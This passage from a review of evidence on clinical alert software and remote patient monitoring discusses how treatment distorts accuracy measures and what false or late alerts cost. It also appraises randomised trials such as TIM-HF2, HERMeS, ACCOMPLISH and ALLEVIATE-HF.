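In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) studied a programme at Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California. The programme provided follow-up calls and early doctor's appointments for patients whose predicted risk of death or readmission within 30 days was at least 25%. Using about 1.5 million hospital stays from before and after it began, the researchers estimated how much the programme would change each patient's chance of readmission.

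The programme's benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35% and tended to shrink towards zero in sicker patients. For hypothetical patients with heart failure, the estimates ranged from a 6-percentage-point fall in the chance of readmission to a 2.5-point rise. A rise isn't necessarily harmful, since a nurse who phones may discover that someone needs to be in hospital. Patients below the 25% cutoff, who did not qualify for the programme, accounted for 63% of all readmissions.

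The programme selected about 40,000 patients a year by risk and prevented an estimated 1,246 readmissions. Marafino and colleagues calculate that selecting a similar number by expected benefit would prevent 2,478. But that figure is the sum of their model's predictions for 2018, and Kaiser had not tried selecting patients this way. For patients below the cutoff, the estimates also depend on how sicker patients with similar characteristics responded. The new method might prevent far fewer than 2,478 readmissions, but the estimates are good reason to doubt that the highest-risk patients always benefit most.

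*Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) recommends measuring how accurately a test detects disease that would benefit from treatment. For example, surgery on a narrowed artery in the neck clearly does more good than harm only when the narrowing is 70% to 99%. Ultrasound has a sensitivity of 89% for narrowing in that range but only 36% for narrowing of 50% to 69%, so a surgeon would learn very little from a single sensitivity for all narrowed arteries.

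A study of home alerts could similarly report the alerts' sensitivity for admissions that a change in medication might have prevented. Clinicians would have to judge which admissions those were, and they would probably disagree about many of them, as they did about the urgency of readings in the Sentinel study.

### Rescued patients look like false alarms

With the reference standard in TIM-HF2, preventing an admission made a correct warning look wrong. The same problem arises wherever past records include treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. If doctors give fluids and a steroid and the pressure does not fall dangerously, a standard evaluation counts the warning as wrong.

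Suppose 100 patients would enter hospital without treatment, and the software flags 80 of them. Nurses treat those 80 and keep 40 of them at home. Of the 60 patients who still enter hospital, the software flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 67%, even though it flagged 80% of the original 100. If the nurses had kept 60 at home, its measured sensitivity would be 50%. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose alerts lead to the most successful treatment can therefore look the least accurate.

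Leaving out the treated patients does not solve the problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022) explains that clinicians tend to treat the patients at highest risk, so the untreated ones are not a fair sample.

Treatment also affects what a model learns. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) warns that scores trained on later adverse events work poorly when patterns of treatment change. If nurses in one programme always responded to a 2 kg weight gain with extra diuretics, few of those patients would be admitted to hospital, and a model trained on the records could learn that such a gain is fairly harmless. It would then underestimate the danger in a programme where nurses did not respond this way.

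The TIM-HF2 data may have this flaw, because Hinrichs and colleagues trained their score on the admissions that still occurred while staff were reviewing everyone's readings. Some patients with low scores may have stayed out of hospital because a nurse looked at their data and acted. If a monitoring centre stopped reviewing such patients, their admissions could rise. TIM-HF3 can't rule this out, because its patients receive standard telemonitoring whatever their score.

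When software scores patients daily, treatment prompted by one alert changes the patient's later readings, so the number of alerts the software would have raised in old records is a poor guide to the number it would raise in use. Schuler and colleagues therefore recommend counting only each patient's first alert. They compared this with counting every alert, using hospital software that scores patients every hour. At one cutoff, counting every alert gave 406,987, of which 7% were correct, meaning the patient deteriorated within 12 hours. Counting only first alerts, and treating any later deterioration as a correct prediction, gave 61,753, of which 14% were correct.

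### Accurate scores that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can remain accurate while its use makes patients worse off. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they are likely to die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from those it helped most. They now die sooner, just as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

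A similar problem can arise in remote monitoring, even though it usually directs extra care to high-risk patients. The table applies the reasoning of van Amsterdam and colleagues to invented figures for 200 patients, half with high scores and half with low scores.

| | Admissions, high score | Admissions, low score | Total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score affects care | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.70 |
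| Alerts lead to treatment that works | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Alerts lead to unnecessary admissions | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Staff stop reviewing patients with low scores | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.62 |

When treatment works, admissions halve and the AUC falls, because patients with high scores do almost as well as the others. When alerts lead doctors to admit people who would have recovered at home, the AUC rises, because each unnecessary admission counts as a correct prediction. When staff neglect patients with low scores, admissions rise and the AUC falls. A clinic that tracked only the AUC would therefore rate the harmful alerts highly and might switch off the ones that worked.

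van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case in which a model adds one yes-or-no characteristic to a policy that had treated everyone alike. Real programmes are messier, so nobody should read benefit or harm directly from a change in AUC.

They prove a similar result about calibration. A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed rates, so that 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. If a score prompts treatment that works, fewer than 20 will have the event. So if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has either left treatment unchanged or changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes were unaffected by the change.

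### Alerts that come too late

An alert can be correct and new to the team but still leave too little time for treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians on when they would start antibiotics, using written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the official onset that many models are trained to predict. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care units*, a 2026 review, found models that predicted onset three to 24 hours ahead. A three-hour warning would come four hours after the average time the surveyed clinicians chose. However, they may have suspected sepsis sooner in a written case than they would on a busy ward.

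When patients are at home, responding to an alert uses up part of the lead time. If an alert comes two days before an admission, a German monitoring centre could meet its 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines and still act too late. The median lead time of 6.5 days in LINK-HF leaves more time to respond, but half of the detected admissions had a shorter warning.

Schuler and colleagues use a simulation to show why timing matters. Their "patients" are objects that drift along a line and have an event if they go too far to the right. Treatment is a single push to the left, which fails if the object is already moving too fast. With alerts at a predicted risk of 20%, 702 of 908 alerts were correct, and in a simulated trial the group with alerts had 606 fewer events than the group without them. With a cutoff of 40%, a slightly larger share of alerts was correct (348 of 435), but the group with alerts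 had only 74 fewer events. Events prevented per correct alert fell from about 0.86 to 0.21, largely because the higher cutoff delayed the alerts and the push came too late.

These figures are rough because the simulated groups differed by chance. At a cutoff of 80%, for example, the trial had 27 fewer events after only 24 alerts. But the drop from 606 to 74 is far too large for chance to explain.

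### What false alerts cost

False alerts take up staff time, which delays treatment for other patients. Suppose a nurse can phone 30 people a day and the software sends 50 alerts. If the nurse can't tell which alerts are correct, only 60% of the flagged patients who need help get a call that day. A stricter cutoff might lower the software's sensitivity from 80% to 65% but reduce alerts enough for 90% of these patients to receive treatment in time. With the other shares from the first example unchanged, the less sensitive setting would prevent about 15 admissions instead of 12.

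Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 38% and 60% of alerts from remote monitoring and other decision-support software. Many of those overrides may have been right, but a habit of dismissing alerts makes it easier to dismiss a correct one.

False alerts can also harm patients. A person who takes extra diuretics without having excess fluid can become dehydrated and faint. Someone who goes to an emergency department because of a false alert may be admitted, since a doctor who sees a frail patient and a worrying reading may prefer to be cautious. In the first example, suppose the software also flags 120 of the 800 patients who were not heading for hospital. If doctors admit one in 20 of them, which is a guess, that adds six admissions and cancels half the benefit.

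Information can also affect how ill people feel. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues mention a trial in which patients with low back pain reported more pain and worse health after an X-ray than after a consultation alone. They suggest that harmless findings on the X-ray gave patients a reason to see themselves as ill. Frequent messages about slightly abnormal readings might do the same.

### When accuracy evidence is enough

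Outcome trials are slow and expensive, and it would be wasteful to repeat one for every change to the software. Accuracy evidence can take the place of a new outcome trial when all of these conditions hold:

1. An outcome trial has shown that the response to the old system's alerts helps patients like those in the programme.
2. Staff respond to the new system's alerts with the same treatments, the same authority and at least the same speed.
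3. The new system flags the same patients as the old one, and no later.
4. The new system does not produce enough additional false alerts to slow the response or harm patients.

Equal sensitivity is not enough to meet the third condition. Two systems that each find 80 of the same 100 patients may have only 60 in common. If the new system replaced the old one, the 20 patients whom only the old system found would lose a treatment that a trial had shown to work, and the 20 whom only the new system found might not benefit as much. Researchers therefore need to run both systems on the same patients and report how many patients both systems find.

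A new system may instead find all the patients the old system found and some additional ones. The benefit to the first group should carry over if the response stays as prompt as before. For the additional patients, Staub, Lord and colleagues set out two assumptions in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*: treatment must reduce their risk by a similar proportion as in the first group, and that risk must be high enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm of treatment. More sensitive tests often detect milder disease, so the second assumption can easily fail. For example, CT scans find more blood clots in the lungs than an older kind of scan, but Lord and colleagues note that the importance of the smallest clots is uncertain.

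Filters for implanted heart rhythm monitors come close to meeting the conditions, because clinics can handle the remaining alerts exactly as before and experts can check whether the hidden ones were false. If acting on true alerts helps patients, a filter that hides only false ones should preserve that benefit.

The result of TIM-HF2 should still apply if a monitoring centre uses the trial's score only to set the order in which staff review patients, and staff still review everyone as promptly as before. If staff reviewed only the top-ranked third of patients each day, the third condition would not be met, because staff in the trial looked at everyone's data.

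Kim and colleagues call Sentinel a scalable path towards the intensive monitoring that reduced deaths in TIM-HF2. They argue that earlier trials failed because they produced too many unfiltered alerts, and that an accurate filter solves this problem. This is plausible, but TIM-HF2 also had physicians on duty around the clock who could change a patient's medication, and Sentinel does not replace them. Most patients in the Sentinel study did not have heart failure, so the TIM-HF2 result provides little evidence about them. Sentinel's agreement with clinicians' votes also does not show that it would identify the patients whom the TIM-HF2 staff helped.

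## Randomised trials of remote monitoring with human or rule-based triage

Kim and colleagues blame unfiltered alerts for the failure of earlier trials, which compared remote monitoring with usual care and did not use AI. Staff read the incoming data themselves or used fixed rules to decide what to read first. The results show what monitoring can achieve without AI and allow a rough test of whether alerts were the problem.

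The first heart failure trials were small and reported large benefits. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) in which monitored patients had a 34% lower risk of death and a 21% lower risk of hospital admission for heart failure. Later, larger trials often found no difference in either outcome. Publication bias may explain part of the change, because journals are less likely to publish a small trial with a disappointing result.

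### Three large trials without a benefit

Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues reported the US trial Tele-HF in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (2010). It enrolled 1,653 people recently hospitalised for heart failure. Patients in the monitoring group were asked to phone an automated system every day and enter their symptoms and weight on the keypad, and their clinicians reviewed the answers. Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitoring group had died or returned to hospital for any reason, compared with 51.5% of the usual-care group. One in seven patients in the monitoring group never used the system, and by the final week only 55% were still using it at least three times a week.

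In the BEAT-HF trial, Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients With Heart Failure*, followed 1,437 patients discharged from six Californian medical centres. The monitored patients sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms electronically. Nurses at a call centre coached them by phone and contacted them when a reading crossed a threshold. Within 180 days, 50.8% of monitored patients and 49.2% of the others had returned to hospital. Yun, Comín-Colet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of mobile health technology combining telemonitoring and teleintervention versus usual care*, call the programme a "soft intervention" because the calls focused on teaching patients about their health.

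In the German trial TIM-HF, described by Spethmann and colleagues, heart failure specialists and nurses staffed a telemedical centre day and night. The 710 patients had severely weakened hearts and had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous two years. The monitoring group sent the centre daily weights, blood pressures and electrocardiograms. The primary outcome, the one a trial is designed to test, was death from any cause. After an average of 21.5 months, the death rates in the two groups were almost the same, with a hazard ratio of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.41).

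Monitoring appeared to help one subgroup of TIM-HF, the 333 patients who had been hospitalised for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression. Over 12 months, the monitored patients lost about 12 days to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, compared with 19 days for those not monitored. A trial with no overall effect will often show a benefit in some subgroup by chance, so the researchers ran a second trial in such patients.

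### TIM-HF2

Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, randomly assigned 1,571 patients who had been admitted for heart failure in the previous 12 months and did not have major depression. The trial ran between 2013 and 2017. Every day, patients in the monitoring group sent in their weight, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, a two-minute electrocardiogram and a rating of their own health.

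The software sorted these data by fixed cutoffs. A patient moved up the list after gaining more than 1 kg in a day, 2 kg in three days or 2.5 kg in eight days. Patients also moved up if their systolic pressure was below 90 or above 140, their heart rate was below 50 or above 100, or their oxygen saturation was below 94%. A blood test every three months also divided patients into a high-risk group, cared for mainly by physicians, and a low-risk group, cared for mainly by nurses.

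Four physicians and five nurses worked at the centre during the day, seven days a week. At night one physician stayed on site and another was on call at home. Nurses phoned every patient once a month. Over the trial, staff reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times and initiated 3,546 medication changes, or between four and five per patient. The patients' own doctors kept overall responsibility, and the trial's design called for the centre to agree changes with them.

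The primary outcome was the share of days lost to unplanned cardiovascular admissions or death from any cause. A patient who died 100 days before the planned end of follow-up lost those 100 days, plus any earlier days in hospital. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year, compared with 24.2 for usual-care patients. The ratio between the groups was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.00), which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

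Most of the gain came from fewer deaths. Monitored patients spent about six days a year in hospital for unplanned cardiovascular reasons, compared with about eight for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was clearer for heart failure alone, at 3.8 days a year compared with 5.6. The centre's staff themselves initiated 57 unplanned cardiovascular admissions. Koehler and colleagues had expected this when they designed the trial, and chose to count days because they thought monitoring might cause more admissions but shorter ones.

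Death from any cause was a secondary outcome. In the monitoring group 61 patients died, compared with 89 in the usual-care group, a hazard ratio of 0.70. Missing patients make this result less certain. More patients left the trial early in the monitoring group (37) than in the usual-care group (15). When the researchers counted deaths up to day 393 for everyone, the hazard ratio was 0.74, and the confidence interval (0.54 to 1.02) now included the possibility of no effect. Both analyses also left out 25 people who were assigned to monitoring but never started it, while the usual-care group had no comparable exclusions. Quality of life did not differ between the groups.

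The reduction in deaths is still plausible, because death is hard to misclassify and the researchers knew whether each analysed patient was alive. But the estimate is based on a difference of 28 deaths in a single trial, and the true effect could be much smaller than 30%.

The researchers stopped the monitoring after a year and used insurance records to follow the patients for another 12 months. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention*, found that 60 of 671 formerly monitored patients died in that second year, as did 65 of 673 in the other group. The formerly monitored group lost 5.95% of days and the other group 6.64%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Over the full two years, the monitored group still lost fewer days, 9.28% compared with 11.78%.

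The simplest explanation is that monitoring helps only while it continues, although the second-year groups were less comparable than the original ones. More usual-care patients had already died, so the monitored group may have included frailer people whom the programme had kept alive. Results from other trials are mixed. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* cites one trial in which six months of monitoring made no difference to deaths after 6.5 years, and another, E-INH, in which there was still a survival benefit after ten years.

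A health system copying TIM-HF2 would need to pay for the staff. *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a commentary from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, says the cost is likely to be high. It also notes that the trial gave little detail about usual care, so it is hard to tell how much the programme would add elsewhere.

### HERMeS

Among recent heart failure trials, HERMeS showed the largest benefit. Yun and colleagues ran it at nine hospitals and one primary care service in Spain. The 506 patients had left hospital within the previous 30 days after an episode of heart failure, a period when the risk of another episode is highest. Their average age was 73, and more than 40% did not own a smartphone.

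Patients in the monitoring group used an app to send their weight, blood pressure and heart rate every day and to answer questions about symptoms. An abnormal reading, a worrying answer or missing data triggered an alarm. The patient's own heart failure team responded to alarms during working hours and could increase the diuretic dose by protocol. The team also held scheduled video appointments with the monitored patients. Patients in the usual-care group saw the same specialists in person, and nurses taught them to weigh themselves and report problems.

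The primary outcome was cardiovascular death or worsening heart failure that needed treatment by drip or injection. Over six months, this happened to 17% of the monitored patients and 41% of the others (hazard ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Heart failure admissions occurred in 7% of the monitored patients and 20% of the others. There were 15 deaths from any cause in the monitored group and 27 in the other group, so few that the size of the effect on mortality is very uncertain.

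An effect this large deserves some suspicion. Yun and colleagues had planned for a fall from 49% to 36%, and no earlier large trial had come close to a two-thirds reduction. The definition of the outcome may have made the effect look larger, because it counted episodes that needed an injection but not those a doctor treated with extra tablets. Teams treated 270 episodes with more oral diuretics in the monitoring group and 155 in the usual-care group. Injections outside hospital were less common in the monitoring group, with 21 compared with 62 in the usual-care group.

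Yun and colleagues interpret this as early treatment stopping episodes from getting worse, which is the aim of monitoring. But the doctors knew which group each patient was in, and a doctor may be more willing to try tablets when they will see the patient's weight again the next morning. The committee that classified the events did not know the groups, but that cannot correct for a difference in how doctors treated the patients. The fall in heart failure admissions is harder to attribute to such a difference, since patients who need to be admitted usually are.

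The trial also can't show how much the alarms contributed, because the monitored patients had the video appointments too.

### Pooled results

Meta-analyses still show an average benefit from monitoring. The 2019 paper on TIM-HF2 cites a Cochrane review of 17 trials of non-invasive monitoring, which found 20% fewer deaths and 30% fewer heart failure admissions. In *Telemonitoring for heart failure* (2023), Scholte, Gürgöze and colleagues pooled 92 studies with more than 36,000 patients. Monitoring was associated with 16% lower odds of death and 19% lower odds of a first heart failure admission. That analysis combined home equipment with implanted sensors, and randomised trials with observational studies.

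Small trials still report large effects. *Comparative Effectiveness of Complex Telemedicine Support in Prevention of Hospitalizations and Mortality*, a 2024 review, describes an Australian trial of 164 patients. After 30 days each group had 11 unplanned admissions, but over about six months the monitored group had 21 readmissions and the control group had 41.

A pooled figure is of limited help to anyone planning a programme because it averages Tele-HF's phone menu with TIM-HF2's round-the-clock physicians, and a new programme will resemble one much more than the other. Brugts (2025), in *Extended and comprehensive e-Health modalities to improve outcome*, also points out that most of the evidence predates wide use of current heart failure drugs. If those drugs already prevent many of the admissions that monitoring used to prevent, the benefit of monitoring will be smaller today. A planned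 Dutch trial, EXCEED-HF, is designed to test this in 244 patients.

### ACCOMPLISH: monitoring after sepsis and pneumonia

There is far less evidence outside heart failure. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of ACCOMPLISH, a trial of 1,286 adults who had gone home from hospital after sepsis or a lower respiratory infection such as pneumonia. About a quarter had been in hospital with COVID-19. The patients came from 19 hospitals in western Pennsylvania, had a median age of 63, and were at moderate or high risk of readmission according to a prediction model.

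ACCOMPLISH is a major trial of remote monitoring for patients recovering from infections. It was smaller than Tele-HF, BEAT-HF and TIM-HF2, although UPMC, the health system and insurer that hosted it, called it the largest randomised trial of remote monitoring ever.

The monitoring used only questionnaires, which patients answered on a phone or other device twice a week for up to 90 days. It did not include temperature, heart rate or oxygen saturation. Yende and colleagues chose questionnaires because they thought patients' reports of symptoms and missed medication might reveal trouble earlier than measurements would.

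The trial compared usual care with four versions of the programme, each combining one of two questionnaires with one of two response teams. The short questionnaire covered signs of a new infection, and the longer one also covered heart failure and chronic lung disease. The standard team had four nurses, who answered alerts and contacted the patient's doctors. The enhanced team had two nurses and two nurse practitioners trained in palliative care, who could diagnose, order tests and prescribe. This team also tried to hold a video visit with each patient in the first week.

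Usual care was good and included a nurse's phone call in the week after discharge to check on the patient and go through their medication. Among usual-care patients insured by UPMC, 42.5% saw a primary care doctor within seven days and 78.9% within 30 days.

#### The adaptive design

ACCOMPLISH assigned its first 250 patients in fixed proportions, with 30% going to usual care and 17.5% to each of the four monitoring groups. An ordinary trial would have kept these proportions throughout. In ACCOMPLISH, the statisticians then analysed the results every three months and estimated the probability that each version of monitoring was the best of the four. New patients had a higher chance of joining the versions that were doing well, while the share assigned to usual care stayed at 30%.

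This approach puts fewer patients into programmes that seem to work badly and collects more data on the promising ones. The mix of groups also changes over time, which could skew the results if patients recruited during a COVID-19 wave were sicker than later ones. The analysis therefore adjusted for the date. By the end, 383 patients had joined the group with the short questionnaire and the enhanced team, compared with 129 in the group with the long questionnaire and the standard team.

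#### Results

The primary outcome was days alive at home, meaning days spent outside hospital and other care facilities. Survivors could score from 0 to 90, and patients who died scored −1, so that even an early death always counted as worse than a long hospital stay.

About 60% of patients spent all 90 days alive at home, so the median was 90 in every group and could not show a difference. The researchers instead used a cumulative odds ratio, which compares the odds that patients in each group spent at least a given number of days, such as 80, alive at home. They assumed that this ratio was the same whichever number was chosen. A ratio above 1 favours monitoring.

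| | Patients | Cumulative odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Returned to hospital | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 399 | | 37.8% | 6.5% |
| Short questionnaire, standard team | 204 | 0.96 (0.70 to 1.32) | 39.7% | 8.8% |
| Long questionnaire, standard team | 129 | 0.86 (0.60 to 1.23) | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| Short questionnaire, enhanced team | 383 | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) | 37.3% | 6.3% |
| Long questionnaire, enhanced team | 171 | 0.96 (0.69 to 1.36) | 36.3% | 8.2% |

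A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data. The trial was designed to detect a ratio of 1.5, and all four intervals lie below that. A small benefit remains possible, but no version had more than a 52.5% probability of being better than usual care.

Of the 887 patients assigned to monitoring, 529 (59.6%) enrolled, and those who enrolled answered 56% of their questionnaires. A benefit limited to people who used the programme would therefore look smaller across the whole group. Yende and colleagues looked for such a benefit and did not find one. The results were similar when they included only enrolled patients, and were also similar for patients who were more and less likely to enrol.

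#### Patients aged 65 and over

Monitoring appeared to harm the 572 patients aged 65 or over. Their cumulative odds ratios were 0.56 with the standard team (95% credible interval 0.36 to 0.85) and 0.67 with the enhanced team (0.45 to 0.98). The share who returned to hospital explains why:

| | Usual care | Standard team | Enhanced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 29.7% | 47.9% | 38.6% |
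| Under 65 | 44.7% | 36.5% | 35.7% |

Yende and colleagues suggest that alerts may have led clinicians to send older patients back to hospital. This worry is reasonable, and unnecessary readmissions would be an example of the harm from false alerts described in the previous section. But Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, notes that nobody judged which readmissions were necessary. Some may have been timely treatment for patients who were deteriorating.

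The usual-care results are a strong reason for caution. Older patients in usual care returned to hospital much less often than younger ones (29.7% compared with 44.7%), for no obvious medical reason. Both monitoring teams are compared with the same 182 older patients, so if those patients did unusually well by chance, both teams would look harmful. If 37.8% of them had returned to hospital, the rate for usual care as a whole, the enhanced team's 38.6% would be similar and only the standard team's 47.9% would be clearly higher. The same age difference in usual care makes monitoring look helpful in younger patients.

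The researchers had planned to examine age before they saw the data, and their model put the probability of a real difference between age groups above 99%. But they also examined about ten subgroups, which made a chance finding more likely. Patients who had spent time in a nursing facility before going home also did worse with monitoring, though that comparison includes only 36 people in usual care. One trial is not enough to show that monitoring makes older people more likely to go to hospital, but a programme for older patients ought to check whether it does.

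### Did alerts overwhelm the staff?

In the trials that reported their workload, programmes with many alerts tended to do better than those with few alerts and prompt answers. We would expect the reverse if too many alerts explained why earlier trials failed.

| | Workload per monitored patient | Who responded | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM-HF2 | About 4 case reviews a month | Physicians and nurses, day and night | Better than usual care |
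| HERMeS | About 8 alarms a month | The patient's heart failure team, in working hours | Better than usual care |
| ACCOMPLISH | About 2 alerts a month | Nurses, or nurses with nurse practitioners | No difference |

ACCOMPLISH is the clearest evidence against the claim. Its questionnaires produced 3,591 alerts in nearly four years, or about 19 a week for eight nurses and nurse practitioners. Staff responded to more than 94% of them. Some staff also had other patients, but such a high response rate makes overload an unlikely explanation. Critical Care Reviews reaches the same conclusion and suggests that the alerts more likely led to extra care without helping patients recover.

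Interviews with 84 of the monitored patients support this. Those who had set off an alert said the team mostly referred them to their primary care doctor or the emergency department, with some advice about symptoms. A heart failure nurse can often respond to fluid retention by arranging a larger diuretic dose, but a new infection usually requires an examination, tests and perhaps antibiotics. The nurse practitioners in the enhanced team could prescribe, yet their patients did no better than those receiving usual care, so giving staff more authority was not enough either.

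These differences also limit how far ACCOMPLISH's results apply to heart failure. Its patients had a different illness and sent no measurements, and their usual care was good enough that monitoring could add less. The trial shows that answering nearly every alert does not guarantee a benefit, but alert overload could still have been a problem in other trials.

HERMeS is a weaker counterexample than its 11,012 alarms from 255 patients suggest, because the patients joined over almost four years at ten centres, and an average centre received only about five alarms a week. Staff probably had time for all of them, although Yun and colleagues did not record how quickly anyone responded. They acknowledge that routine use could require more staff. A team with a thousand such patients would receive nearly 2,000 alarms a week, and HERMeS provides no evidence that the benefit would persist at that volume.

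TIM-HF2, the trial that Kim and colleagues hope to match with Sentinel, did not use especially selective triage. Its systolic blood pressure cutoff of 140 was the same as that of the fixed-threshold system that performed poorly on false alerts in the Sentinel study. Deaths still fell because the centre had enough staff to review the flagged patients. The staff carried out about 22 case reviews a day across the trial.

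The software's priority list is only one possible reason why TIM-HF2 succeeded and other trials failed. Compared with Tele-HF, TIM-HF2 also had specialist physicians on duty, let them initiate changes of medication, and recruited patients in whom an earlier trial had suggested a benefit. Any of these differences could have produced the result. TIM-HF is a closer comparison, since both trials had a specialist centre open day and night. TIM-HF found no benefit, so that kind of staffing is evidently not sufficient. But TIM-HF2 introduced the software, the blood test and a different choice of patients together, so no analysis can separate their effects.

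Low use of the phone system explains the Tele-HF result at least as well as overload does, because staff cannot act on readings that patients never send. Yun and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of connection with local health services, but this fits poorly with the trial's design, in which the patients' own clinicians reviewed the answers. They attribute the BEAT-HF result to the content of the calls. None of these trials varied the number of alerts while keeping the response the same, so all of these explanations, including overload, remain guesses.

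A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. An accurate filter might let a smaller team achieve what nine physicians and nurses achieved during the day in Berlin. If so, it would mainly make an effective programme cheaper or available to more patients. It would do little for a programme like ACCOMPLISH, whose staff already answered nearly every alert.

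## Randomised trials of algorithmic alerts in heart failure

Trials that compare monitoring with usual care cannot separate the effect of alerts from the effect of daily weighing and regular contact with nurses. In a trial with a withheld-alert control, every patient has the same sensor and the same software analyses the readings, but nobody sees the alerts for patients in one arm. Any difference between the arms beyond chance then comes from the alerts and what people do about them. ALLEVIATE-HF used this control with an implant, and LINK-HF2 used it with a chest patch.

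### ALLEVIATE-HF

*Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions* (Butler, Kahwash and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 711 people to an intervention or control group. All had symptoms of heart failure and a recent sign of trouble, such as an admission in the past year, and all received Medtronic's Reveal LINQ, an implanted heart rhythm monitor. Their average age was 71, and 68% had the form of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat but does not fill properly. The trial ran at 52 US sites from September 2020 to June 2025. Medtronic paid for it, according to HealthDay's *Device Driven Nurse Led Intervention Safe but Neutral for Heart Failure Outcomes* (2026).

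Experimental software calculated a risk score from breathing, heart rhythm, physical activity and the electrical resistance of the chest. In the intervention group, a high score alerted a central team of nurses, who first checked for reasons not to treat, such as another illness. If they found none, the patient took a higher dose of diuretics for four days, as a doctor had prescribed in advance. The software also ran in the control group, but doctors treated those patients as usual without seeing its output.

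Neither the patients nor the clinics knew who was in which group for the first 13 months, or until someone contacted the patient about a high score, according to Syfrah (2020), a website that copies records from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. After 13 months, the control patients also switched to alert-guided care. Many intervention patients therefore knew their group when they answered questions about their health. If that biased their answers, it probably made the intervention look better than it was.

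The main analysis covered only the 426 patients who had at least one high-risk alert. In most trials, excluding patients because of something that happened after the trial began would make the groups less comparable. The withheld-alert control avoids this problem because the software produced alerts in the same way in both groups, and a patient's first alert came before any treatment it could prompt.

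#### The win ratio

Butler and colleagues combined five outcomes using a win ratio, which pairs every intervention patient with every control patient. Pairing about 207 patients with 219 gives roughly 45,000 pairs. The method compares the patients in each pair on the most serious outcome first. If one died of cardiovascular disease and the other did not, the survivor's group wins the pair.

If death does not separate the two patients, they are compared on heart failure admissions, then on episodes of worsening heart failure treated outside hospital. Both had to occur within 60 days of the start of a high-risk period. The next outcome is the score on the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, on which patients rate their symptoms and physical limits from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. The last is the distance a patient can walk in six minutes. The win ratio is the number of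 pairs the intervention group wins divided by the number it loses, so a ratio above 1 favours the intervention.

The method ranks death above a poor walking test result, whereas a simple count of "any event" treats them equally. But a pair decided by a few metres of walking counts as much as a pair decided by a death. If 15% of patients in each group die or have a heart failure event, 72% of pairs will contain no patient with either outcome, and the questionnaire or walking test will decide those pairs.

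#### Results

The win ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01, p = 0.06), meaning the intervention group had the better outcome in about 44 of every 100 untied pairs. The groups differed somewhat from the start, according to figures from the American College of Cardiology. The event counts in the last row come from Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT*, a critical commentary on the trial.

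| | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 357 | 354 |
| Previous heart attack | 24% | 16% |
| Questionnaire score at the start | 66.2 | 63.1 |
| At least one high-risk alert | 58% | 62% |
| Cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events | 133 | 93 |

The difference in questionnaire scores matters because the trial scored patients on how much their answers changed, and people who start with a higher score have less room to improve. When Butler and colleagues adjusted for the difference, the win ratio rose to 1.02 (0.80 to 1.31). This was not the planned main analysis, but it suggests that the 0.79 mostly reflects a chance imbalance in starting scores. The questionnaire very likely decided a large share of the pairs, because otherwise the adjustment would have moved the ratio much less.

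It does not explain the deaths and heart failure events, which were more common in the intervention group, with a hazard ratio of 1.43 (0.95 to 2.15, p = 0.09). Chance could have produced this difference, and the larger number of previous heart attacks in the intervention group may have contributed. Nurses who phone patients may also discover episodes that would otherwise go unrecorded. Still, the interval includes at most a 5% reduction in events, so the programme as the nurses ran it is unlikely to have had a worthwhile benefit.

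The extra diuretics seem to have been safe. Three of 931 courses (0.32%) led to a serious adverse event linked to the medication, below the 5% limit the trial had set as acceptable.

### Did the alerts or the response fail?

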